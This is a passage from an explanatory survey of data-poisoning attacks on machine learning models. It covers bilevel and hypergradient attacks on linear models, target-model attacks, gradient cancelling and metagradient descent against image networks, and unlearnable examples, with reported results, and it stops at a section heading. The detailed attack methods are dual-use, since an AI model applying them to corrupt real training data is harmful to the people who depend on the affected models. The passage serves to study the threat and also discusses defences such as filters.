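Biggio and colleagues used this kind of loop in their 2012 attack on support vector machines, and Mei and Zhu extended it to a broad family of learners.

In logistic regression, the second derivative in the formula has two parts:

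$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial x} = \big(m_\theta(x) - y\big)\,I + m_\theta(x)\big(1 - m_\theta(x)\big)\,x\,\theta^\top$$

Here $m_\theta(x)$ is the model's predicted probability for the poison point, $y$ is the point's label and $I$ is the identity matrix. The part with $I$ describes how moving the point changes the direction of its push on the parameters. The rest describes how the strength of that push changes, since moving the point changes how wrong the model is about it. If the model is already confident and right about the point, both parts are close to zero, and moving it slightly has almost no effect.

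Mei and Zhu note that changing a training point affects a support vector machine only if the point is a support vector, meaning roughly that it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. An attacker who starts with an ordinary, correctly labelled example may therefore have no gradient to follow, because moving the point slightly has no effect on the model. Flipping the label first usually solves this problem because it puts the point on the wrong side of the boundary.

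The derivation also assumes a smooth loss, which some learners don't have. For instance, a penalty on the absolute sizes of the parameters has a kink at zero. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, handle such kinks by smoothing them, calculating hypergradients at several nearby points and gradually reducing the smoothing. They tested the method on a linear regression with this kind of penalty and 100 synthetic training points. The attacker could change every target value, as long as the sum of the squared changes was no more than about 3% of the sum of the squared original values. This limit allows a typical change of about 17%.

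The attack raised the error on the attacker's evaluation data from 8.5 to about 17. The best of 2,000 random attacks with the same budget reached 11.3. On fresh data the gap was smaller, 13.4 against 10.7, so part of the optimised attack's advantage was specific to the evaluation data.

### Why the starting point matters

The loop can stop far from the best attack. Suppose the attacker in the one-slope example starts the poison point at (0.5, 0.8), which is above the clean line. The point pulls the slope up to 1.04, and following the hypergradient raises it further. The loop ends near (0.47, 1), where the slope is 1.06 and any small move reduces the error. The corner (1, −1) produces 46 times as much squared error, but to get there in small steps the point would have to cross the clean line, where it does no damage. If the point starts exactly on that line, the hypergradient is zero and the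 point never moves.

A position like (0.47, 1) is a local optimum, meaning it is better than every nearby position but not the best overall. There can be very many local optima when there are many poison points and many features. Suya and colleagues note in their work on model-targeted attacks that gradient-based attacks often get stuck in bad local optima. The usual remedy is to run the loop from several starting points and keep the best result.

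The order of the calculations can also affect how much damage the poison does. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of optimising poison points in batches to attack ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared parameters. An earlier method added each batch to the data only when it was time to optimise that batch. Their method added all the poison points at the start, then optimised one batch at a time. On house-price data, their method raised the model's training error by up to 7.8% more than the earlier one, with the same number of poison points.

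The learner may also respond to the attack by changing its settings. Costa and colleagues describe an attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2021) that accounts for the learner retuning the penalty using the poisoned data. As the number of poison points grew, the retuned penalty became stronger, which made the model more stable but forced its parameters closer to zero.

### Aiming for a chosen model

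An attacker can decide what the trained model should look like and then search for data that produces it, instead of maximising the error directly. This works for any goal that a model can represent, including goals that barely affect overall accuracy.

Mei and Zhu tested this on 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality label. Their hypothetical attacker wanted a support vector machine to predict quality from alcohol content alone. To get a target model, they relabelled the wines by alcohol content and trained on those labels. They then kept the original quality labels and used the hypergradient loop to alter the measurements until the learner's parameters matched the target's. The attack needed 28% less total squared change than a simpler one that moved each wine separately to the nearest point where the target model had zero loss.

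In a similar test, an attack made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" while changing the training data 41% less than removing the word from every email would. In both cases the attacker could alter every training record, which is far more access than a small poisoning budget allows.

When the attacker can only add points, the method of Suya and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the genuine data and the poison points chosen so far.
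2. Find the point in the feasible set where the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the training data.

Each new point is one that the target model fits much better than the current model does, so adding it moves the learner towards the target. In the one-slope example with a target slope of 0, the method can choose the corner (1, −1) every time, and it reaches the target after exactly four points. The attacker doesn't have to set the number of points in advance.

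The limit that Suya and colleagues proved on the remaining distance applies to convex losses with suitable regularisation, and to any target that training on some dataset could produce. After $T$ poison points, no possible input has a loss under the learner's model that exceeds its loss under the target by more than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha(T) + L(D_{\text{tr}}, \theta_{\text{target}}) - L(D_{\text{tr}}, \theta_{\text{clean}})}{\gamma\,T}$$

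$\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the task and the target, and $\alpha(T)$ grows only as fast as the logarithm of $T$. The difference between the two losses in the numerator measures how much worse the target fits the genuine data. The distance shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of points, so with enough points the attacker can get as close to the target as they like.

They also proved a minimum number of points. If the learner ends up with the target model, no other model $\theta$ can have a lower total loss on the genuine and poison data together. The poison points must therefore make up for the target's worse fit to the genuine data, and each can contribute only a limited amount. Leaving out the penalty, this means that the number of poison points $p$ must satisfy

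$$p \;\ge\; \frac{L(D_{\text{tr}}, \theta_{\text{target}}) - L(D_{\text{tr}}, \theta)}{\max_z \big[\ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta_{\text{target}})\big]}$$

for every $\theta$ that fits the genuine data better than the target does. In the one-slope example, comparing the target slope of 0 with the clean slope of 1 shows only that the attacker needs more than 1.3 points. Comparing it with slopes closer and closer to 0 raises the minimum to 4, which is exactly the number that the attack uses.

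The table shows how close the attack came to the minimum on support vector machines. In the income task, the aim was to misclassify every member of one low-income group. In the other tasks, the aim was to reach a given overall error.

| Task | Target | Points added | Proved minimum | Poisoning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income (Adult) | Whole group wrong | 1,866 | 1,667 | 10.6 |
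| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 11.8 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 29.6 |
| Dog or fish photos | 10% error | 32 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Dog or fish photos | 30% error | 169 | 83 | 8.6 |

On the income data, the attack was close to optimal. On the images, another method might need only about half as many points. The digit classifier is still hard to push to these targets, since even 10% error requires poisoned points to make up more than a fifth of the combined data.

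These minimums apply to one particular bad model. A different model with the same error might need fewer points, and Suya and colleagues chose their target models by a rule of thumb. Costa and colleagues point out that an attack guaranteed to reach its target may not do the most damage possible with a fixed number of points.

How an attack reaches the target can still make a large difference. Suya and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, which is designed to produce the target exactly, using copies of just two points. The two methods did about equally well against support vector machines on the two image tasks. Against logistic regression on the dog and fish photos, 181 points from the newer method cut accuracy from 98.5% to 72.5%, while accuracy was 99.5% with the same number from the older one. The older method's search becomes very hard with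 the logistic loss, so its failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Solving the problem exactly

Following gradients or aiming for a target doesn't rule out a more harmful attack, so some researchers use global optimisation to do so. They first replace the learner's half of the problem with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. For these models, only the trained parameters meet that condition, so the replacement turns the bilevel problem into a single-level problem with constraints without changing its solution.

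Branch and bound is a standard way to solve such problems. The solver divides the possible attacks into regions and calculates an upper bound on the damage that any attack in each region can do. It discards any region whose bound is below the damage done by the best attack found so far, and divides the others further. When the highest remaining bound equals the damage done by the best attack, the solver has proved that attack optimal.

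Guedes-Ayala and colleagues used this approach for categorical data, such as a house's neighbourhood. A dataset usually stores a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, and a poison point must have the same form. Earlier attacks on regression treated these entries as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards, or left them fixed. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues made each entry a choice between 0 and 1 within the optimisation, which turns the attack into a mixed-integer problem.

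The commercial solver Gurobi could find the optimum only for toy cases, with one poison point and at most two features of each type. At realistic sizes it could not complete the first stage of its search. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic that first optimises the numerical features with the categories fixed. Then, for each poison point in turn, it tries the categories that push the prediction up the most and those that push it down the most, and keeps whichever set gives the model the larger error.

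At poisoning rates from 3.8% to 16.7%, this raised the error on unseen house-price data by 4% to 6% more than the best previous attack did. With a weaker penalty in the regression, the gain was 11% to 31%. On healthcare data, which has only three numerical features, the gain was at most 3.6%. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they don't know how far these attacks are from the optimum.

Costa and colleagues avoided the difficulty with categories by using only numerical features, and focused on making the logistic regression problem easier to solve exactly. A training point's push depends on its features and on $\alpha$, the model's probability for the wrong label. Both are unknown for a poison point, so they treated the whole push as a single unknown, which made the zero-gradient condition linear.

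They still have to ensure that each $\alpha$ agrees with the model. Let $s$ be the model's score for a point, with the sign chosen so that a larger $s$ means a worse mistake. The loss on the point is then $\phi(s) = \log(1+e^s)$, and a standard inequality holds for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\phi(s) + \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha) - \alpha s \;\ge\; 0$$

The two sides are equal only when $\alpha$ is the correct probability. Costa and colleagues add a single constraint that the sum of the left-hand sides over all points must not exceed zero. Since none of the left-hand sides can be negative, they must all be zero, which makes every probability correct. The only difficult terms left are products of two unknowns, which link each poison point's push to the model's parameters.

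### Attacks on eight datasets

Costa and colleagues first measured the damage with a fast local solver. They trained on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They repeated this for five random splits, keeping the best of five starting points each time. The poison labels alternated between the two classes.

Their budgets of 5% to 20% are percentages of the clean training points, rounded down to a whole number of points. After the attacker adds the points, the poisoning rate is at most 4.8% for the smallest budget and 16.7% for the largest. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

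| Dataset and task | Clean training points (approx.) | Features | Loss at 5% budget | Loss at 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy: breast cancer diagnosis | 205 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket: direction of the S&P 500 | 375 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| fgl: type of glass | 64 | 9 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| College: classifying universities | 233 | 17 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| OJ: choice of brand | 321 | 10 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
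| Banknote: counterfeit detection | 412 | 4 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Ionosphere: radar signals | 105 | 33 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Spambase: spam filtering | 1,380 | 57 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

About 70 poison emails among 1,450 lowered the spam filter's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Ten poison records among 215 lowered the cancer model's accuracy by 1.4 points. The stock-market model's accuracy barely changed, but it was only 51% before the attack and could hardly have fallen further.

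The spam filter's accuracy hardly fell beyond the 5% poisoning budget, but further poisoning still raised the total loss on clean training data from about 908 to 998. At budgets of 10% and above, the correlation between the filter's predictions and the true labels was close to zero.

Costa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between datasets, such as how confident the clean model is and how easily its parameters move, but did not test these explanations. The comparison is also slightly uneven because they used the same penalty for every dataset, so it counted for relatively more in small datasets such as fgl than in the spam data. The solver could also choose impossible values, such as fractions for medical scores that must be whole numbers.

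On seven of the datasets, running the attack from all five starts together took less than a second on average. On the spam data, it took between 8 and 68 seconds.

### Why proof of optimality is out of reach

Finding the attacks took seconds, but Costa and colleagues could not prove that any of them was the best possible. They gave a global solver one hour for each combination of dataset, budget and formulation, and none of the 128 runs produced a proof. On the cancer data at the 5% budget, the strongest attack they found gave a total clean loss of about 46, while the lowest proven upper bound was about 74. An undiscovered attack could therefore produce a loss up to 62% higher.

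Across all datasets and budgets, the new formulation left gaps of between 4% and 78%, while the direct formulation left gaps of up to 227%. When both formulations found an attack, the two attacks were usually almost equally strong. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ceilings are too high rather than the attacks too weak.

The products of unknowns make the problem difficult. To calculate a ceiling, the solver replaces each product with simple limits that depend on the range of each factor. If two numbers can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and both are 0.5, these limits allow their product to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. Narrowing both ranges to between 0.4 and 0.6 tightens the limits to between 0.24 and 0.26.

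Costa and colleagues found ways to narrow the ranges for the model's parameters, but not for the poison points, whose probabilities $\alpha$ could still be almost anything from 0 to 1. On the spam data, even the smallest budget involves about 4,000 of these products, one for each pair of parameter and poison point. Splitting the ranges into smaller pieces tightens the limits, but the number of combinations of pieces grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

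### A cheap rule that works almost as well

Some attackers may not need bilevel optimisation to poison linear classifiers. In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Vascon and colleagues proposed a heuristic that places each poison point where examples of one class are most densely packed and gives it the label of another class. With enough of these points, no straight boundary can separate the classes.

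To save time, the method builds each poison point as a weighted mixture of a few genuine examples and adjusts only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. Colour photos, which have 3,072 values, needed about 30. The attacker needs data similar to the learner's training set, but not the set itself, and never has to retrain the model.

Cinà and colleagues compared this heuristic with gradient-based bilevel attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression, using pairs of digits and pairs of photo classes. The heuristic did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the learner used a weak penalty. It was also much faster. The bilevel attack took 4.7 hours to make 75 poison photos against a logistic regression that separates frogs from ships, while the heuristic took nine seconds. The bilevel attack slows down on inputs with many features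 because the time needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

This result shows that the heuristic can match a gradient-based search, but not that either comes close to the worst possible attack, because the gradient-based search may have stopped at a local optimum. In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues found that the most damaging position for a single point was far from where their heuristic put it. The experiments also used only 300 or 400 training images, with poisoning rates of up to 20%. But the result fits the earlier finding that four leading attacks did about equally well on any given dataset.

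The heuristic's points are also easy to recognise. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that they form a tight cluster near the centre of the class they invade. One of their filters flags any point that is unusually close to its neighbours, and another uses distances from the class centres. On both digits and photos, each filter caught every poison point without flagging a genuine one. But they designed the filters for this attack. Bilevel attacks tend to produce outliers instead, because the best solution usually lies at the edge of the feasible set, as it did at the corner (1, −1). A filter that looks for crowded points could miss a lone point there, while one that looks for outliers would have a better chance of finding it.

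## Can small budgets lower the overall accuracy of neural networks?

Linear models are easier to attack, but most software that recognises images uses neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and there can be millions of them.

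Careless errors do little harm to neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added mislabelled images to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 2.9%, ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, lost only 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. The first optimised attacks did little more damage. But in 2025 an attack that altered 2.5% of the training images cut the accuracy of a smaller network of the same family by 14 percentage points.

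### Why the simple-model method breaks down

The hypergradient formula for simple models assumes that training has a single best solution, which shifts smoothly when the data change. Adding a second layer to the one-slope model is enough to break this assumption. The model now predicts $y = abx$, with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. On the 100 clean points, its loss is $2(ab-1)^2$, so every pair with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). At any of these solutions the Hessian is

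$$H = 4\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det H = 16\,(a^2b^2 - 1) = 0$$

A matrix whose determinant is zero has no inverse, so the formula fails. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the model predicts 0 for every input, so a zero gradient no longer guarantees a good fit.

Unlike the perfect solutions of this small model, those of a real network generally don't all make the same predictions. The solution that the learner reaches depends on choices that an attacker may not know. These include the random starting values, the training algorithm and the design of the network, as He, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*. Poison that works against one trained network may therefore fail against another trained on the same data.

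Network size is a further obstacle. The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters has 100 trillion entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. Learners also rarely train a network to a minimum, because doing so takes too much computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) points out that attackers therefore usually apply the formula to a partly trained model, where it holds only approximately.

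### Differentiating the training steps

An attacker can avoid the Hessian by treating training as one long calculation and differentiating it step by step. Suppose the learner trains the original one-slope model by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, and the poison point is at $(1, y)$. Each step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.1\,\big(5\theta_t - (4 + y)\big) = 0.5\,\theta_t + 0.1\,(4 + y)$$

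If the attacker raises $y$ by a small amount, the last step adds 0.1 times that amount to the slope. The step before it also added 0.1 times that amount, but the last step halved this to 0.05. The step before that contributed 0.025, and so on. The contributions add up to 0.2, which matches the hypergradient formula.

In 2017, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues used this idea in an attack called back-gradient optimisation. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the attack differentiates through only a fixed number of training steps. This saves computation but misses part of the effect. In the one-slope example, the last two steps account for 0.15 of the 0.2.

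Back-gradient optimisation worked on a sample of 1,000 handwritten digits. Lu and colleagues then ran it on the full MNIST collection, which has 60,000 training digits, at a poisoning rate of 2.9%. Against a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, the attack took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. The attack was slow partly because it creates poison points one at a time. They also found that it weakened as the training set grew, even at the same poisoning rate.

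Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent, uses the hypergradient formula again, but without writing out the Hessian, $H$. The formula needs only the product of the inverse of $H$ and one list of numbers, $b$. This product is the solution $v$ of $Hv = b$. The standard conjugate gradient method finds $v$ by multiplying $H$ by a series of trial lists, and software can do each multiplication without storing $H$.

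The attack alternates between 20 ordinary training steps for the learner's network and one step by the attacker to raise that network's loss on clean data. The attacker adjusts the parameters of a second network, which turns genuine images into poison, rather than adjusting the poison images directly. The second network can produce thousands of poison images at once, so a larger budget takes no longer. The poison images keep their original labels, and they look similar to genuine images because the second network first learns to reproduce them.

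This attack cost ResNet-18 5.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, after 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

### Which bad models can poison produce?

Much worse networks exist close to the ones that this attack produces. In one test on MNIST, total gradient descent ascent changed a network's parameters by 74%, measured by their overall size, and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. An attacker who could overwrite the parameters directly needed to change them by only 50% to lower accuracy by 25 points. Either the attack was too weak to find such parameters, or no small set of poisoned data could produce them.

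Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, investigated both possibilities with an attack called gradient cancelling, which refines an earlier attack on linear models by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker first makes a bad target network by overwriting the parameters of a good one. Training can settle at the target only if the total gradient there is zero, so the attacker looks for poison that cancels the gradient of the genuine data:

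$$\min_{D_p}\; \frac{1}{2}\,\Big\lVert\, g_{\text{clean}} + \frac{p}{n}\, g_{\text{poison}} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients of the genuine and poison points, both calculated at the target. Since the target stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain during the search.

For some targets, cancelling is impossible with a small budget. The calculation is simplest in logistic regression. Let $t$ be the target model's score in favour of a point's label, so that $t$ is positive when the model is right. Multiplying the point's gradient by the target's parameters gives

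$$\theta^\top \nabla_\theta\, \ell = \frac{-t}{1 + e^{t}}$$

For a genuine point that the target gets badly wrong, this number is positive and can be as large as the mistake. Poison must offset it with negative numbers, but the expression never falls below −0.278. It reaches this minimum when the target gives the poison point's label a probability of 78%. At higher probabilities, the point hardly pushes on the model at all. The number of poison points per genuine point must therefore satisfy

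$$\frac{p}{n} \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\theta^\top g_{\text{clean}}}{0.278}$$

If $\theta^\top g_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.1, for example, the attacker needs 36 poison points for every 100 genuine ones, a poisoning rate of 26%. If $\theta^\top g_{\text{clean}}$ is negative, there is no threshold. Least squares has no threshold either, because its gradients can be arbitrarily large in both directions.

In a neural network, a version of this threshold applies to the last layer. The poison must reach it and also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers. Even then, training may end somewhere else. For example, the gradient in the two-layer model is zero at (0, 0) without any poison, yet training from a random start almost never ends there.

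The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 2.9%.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Wrong labels | Back-gradient | Total gradient descent ascent | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 23 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
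| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 0.2 | – | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7 | – | – | 4.4 | 13.2 |

Gradient cancelling did far more damage than the older attacks, so those attacks had been too weak, but the threshold also mattered. The target for ResNet-18 was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean network, and the estimated threshold for producing it was a poisoning rate of 56%. A more cautious version of the threshold, which is guaranteed to hold for ten classes, is about 24%. A rate of 2.9% therefore could not have produced the target, yet it lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, almost two thirds of the target's loss. Raising the rate to 50% increased the loss to only 18.3 points.

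These figures are for poison images that could contain pixel values no real image has, a condition that later proved important.

### Poison that survives retraining

Gradient cancelling prepares poison for one set of parameters, but the learner's next training run may end at another. An attacker can respond by optimising the poison against many networks and averaging the results. Lu and colleagues tried an existing attack of this kind with 24 networks. It took 108 hours and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 2.1 points.

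He and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach, sharpness-aware poisoning. They train one network on the poisoned data, then shift its parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most. The attacker improves the poison against this shifted network:

$$\min_{D_p}\; \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho}\; Q(\hat\theta + v)$$

$Q$ is a score that is low when the attack succeeds, $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters, $v$ is a shift in those parameters and $\rho$ limits its size. If the poison works even under the shift that is worst for the attack, it is more likely to work on whatever parameters retraining produces. One extra gradient computation approximates this worst shift well, so the method adds little computing time.

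In attacks on single chosen images, the method raised the success rate from 73% to 80% when the learner used the type of network the attacker expected, and from 43% to 48% when the learner used a different type, VGG11. Changing the network therefore lowered the success rate much more than the method raised it. For attacks on overall accuracy, He and colleagues tested the method only with at least half of the training images altered.

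### Poison made during training

An attacker who can watch training doesn't need to predict the final model. This threat is familiar from distributed training, where many computers calculate gradients and send them to a central server, and even one that sends false gradients can ruin the model. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) asked whether an attacker who can submit only images could also ruin the model.

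At every training step, the attacker calculates a malicious gradient, then searches for images that produce something close to it. The most effective malicious gradient was the average genuine gradient with each parameter's value shifted by a multiple of its normal variation. Each shift looks unremarkable, but together they disrupt the model's training. An image that produces the exact gradient may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 photo has only 3,072 adjustable values and a network has many more parameters.

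When poison images with valid pixel values made up 1% of each batch, training broke down in three of four runs on a convolutional network using plain gradient descent. The same attack lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3% against Adam, a popular variant that rescales each update. Adam limits how far a misleading gradient can move the parameters in one step. False gradients sent directly still reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, against both training methods.

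The 1% in this experiment is not comparable with the other budgets, because this attacker sees the network's current parameters and supplies new poison at every training step. Someone who contributes to a dataset before training starts can do neither. The new poison at each step also makes the number of different poison images far larger than 1% of an ordinary dataset.

### Differentiating the whole training run

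Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, returned to the problem of poison chosen in advance. Their method differentiates through every step of training, whereas back-gradient optimisation includes only some of the steps. They call the result the metagradient, another name for the hypergradient.

Let $s_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, which includes the network's parameters, and let $z$ be the poison. Each step turns one state into the next, $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$. If $\phi$ is the loss of the finished network on clean images, the metagradient is

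$$\frac{d\phi}{dz} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}$$

In each term, the first factor is how much a change at one training step affects the finished network, and the second is how much the poison directly affects that step. In the one-slope example, the terms are the contributions 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The computer calculates the first factors backwards from the last step, using each one to work out the next.

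The method visits the states of training in reverse order, and storing all of them would take too much memory. It therefore saves a few states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the others. The reruns must match the original exactly, so the order of the images and every other random choice stay fixed. For a run of 1,024 steps divided into 32 segments, the method keeps about 64 states in memory and performs about three runs' worth of training steps. Differentiating each step adds more computation, but Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to two billion parameters.

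### Why training must first be made smooth

With ordinary training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally useless for improving the poison. Each training step in the one-slope example halves the effect of earlier changes, but later steps in a network can magnify it, so a slight change to one image can lead training to a different end point. The slope at one setting of the poison is then a poor guide to the effect of even a small change to the poison.

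Engstrom and colleagues measured this problem by training a network three times: on the original images, on images shifted slightly in a random direction, and on images shifted twice as far. If training is smooth, a parameter that rises after the first shift should usually rise again after the second. Their score ranges from −1, when every parameter reverses direction, to 1, when none does, and gives more weight to parameters that move further.

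They then tried changes to the network and kept those that raised the score. They replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. A tiny change can switch which value max pooling passes on, whereas an average changes gradually. They also moved the layers that rescale the network's internal values to before the non-linear functions, and divided the network's final outputs by ten. With these changes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 92.8% for an ordinary network to 92.4%.

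### From 92% to 78%

With useful metagradients available, the attack follows much the same loop as the one for simple models:

1. Take 1,000 of the 40,000 training images as the first version of the poison.
2. Train a new network on all 40,000 images, with new random starting values and a new order.
3. Measure its loss on a batch of separate validation images and calculate the metagradient.
4. Move every poison value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
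5. Project the poison onto the feasible set, and return to the second step.

The fourth and fifth steps together are

$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z + \eta\,\text{sign}(g)\big)$$

where $g$ is the metagradient, $\eta$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Only the signs of the metagradient's entries count, so a few very large slopes can't dominate the update. Because the network is new each time, the poison has to work for many starting values and orders.

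At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, the attack lowered accuracy on unseen test images from 92.4% to 78%. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at the same poisoning rate.

The attacker in this test designed the poison for a smoothed network, which a real learner would have no reason to use, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ordinary version of the network on the same poison. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, which means about 70% of the damage carried over. This is a fairly easy test of whether poison transfers between networks, since the two have the same basic design and the attacker still knew the other 39,000 training images. A learner with a different type of network or different data might lose less accuracy.

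However, the 1,000 images were selected at random, and an attacker who chose which ones to alter might do more damage.

### The role of valid pixels

The result for gradient cancelling differs from the earlier one, in which it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points on the same dataset. In a footnote, Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that each poison point be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Extreme pixel values give a poison point much more leverage, as distance does for a point in least squares. But an ordinary image file can't store such values, so an attacker who submits photos couldn't use them.

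Tests on MNIST by Lu and colleagues support this explanation, although the effect there was smaller. Limiting the poison to the pixel range of the genuine images reduced the accuracy loss from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network. This removed about half of the damage on MNIST, while nearly all of it seems to have disappeared on CIFAR-10. Other differences between the experiments, such as the network and how the learner trained it, may have contributed.

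Metagradient descent is therefore far stronger than gradient cancelling when the poison must consist of valid images. Without that requirement, the published accuracy losses are similar, at 14.4 and 13.7 points. The comparison of valid images may also favour metagradient descent because it can adjust labels as well as pixels, whereas Lu and colleagues changed only the pixels in their own experiments. Metagradient descent may even give an image a mixed label, such as 60% cat and 40% ship, which most datasets cannot record.

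Engstrom and colleagues did not rerun total gradient descent ascent, so its loss of 5.5 points is not directly comparable with either result.

### A cheaper Hessian

The Hessian-based approach has also improved. Liao and colleagues replaced conjugate gradient in total gradient descent ascent with KFAC, an approximation that ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two matrices have a million each and are easy to invert.

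On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 2.9%, the new version lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the original. The new version took 6.2 hours instead of 21.5. On MNIST, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.8 to 5.4 points for logistic regression and from 1.5 to 4.0 for a small network.

KFAC is a rougher approximation than conjugate gradient but produced stronger poison. Conjugate gradient is reliable only where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is often not the case partway through training a network. KFAC avoids this problem because it approximates a related matrix in which no direction has downward curvature. Liao and colleagues' results show that better hypergradients make stronger attacks, but not that this approach now matches gradient cancelling or metagradient descent. They did not compare their attack with either method,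 and the small network they used was only 64% accurate before the attack.

### Altering nearly every image

Some published attacks reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing with hard-to-see changes to its training images. Their budget is small per image, but they change nearly all of the images. Researchers usually propose them as a way to protect published photos. The owner could alter the photos before publishing them, so that nobody can train a useful model on them. The altered photos are called unlearnable examples.

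One version, error-minimising noise, gives each image a faint pattern that makes its label easy to predict. The network relies on these patterns and learns little about the objects in the photos, so it fails on clean images, which lack these patterns. Error-maximising noise instead turns each training image into an adversarial example against an existing network.

He et al. tested error-maximising noise on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. When they altered every training image, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 11.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was still 88.2% when they altered 80% of the images, and 92.2% when they altered half. With the sharpness-aware method, accuracy was 9.6% when they altered every image, 84.6% when they altered 80%, and 90.1% when they altered half.

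A network can evidently learn a lot from the images that remain clean. Error-maximising noise in half the training set did less than a fifth of the damage that metagradient descent did by altering 2.5%, although the networks differed and metagradient descent could change each image much more. Unlearnable examples therefore matter when one party controls nearly all of a dataset, and pose little threat from an outsider who contributes a small part of it.

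With that much control, elaborate optimisation may not help. Liao and colleagues compared ways of computing unlearnable examples for CIFAR-10. Their bilevel attack took 3.8 hours and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 42%, while error-minimising noise took less than half an hour and reduced it to 33%.

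## Can poison harm one person or group while overall accuracy looks normal?

A model poisoned to fail on one person or group can still pass an accuracy test that would reveal widespread damage. If an attacker changes the prediction for just one of 10,000 test images, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. Changing one prediction also takes much less poison than lowering accuracy everywhere.

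### Why one prediction takes so little poison

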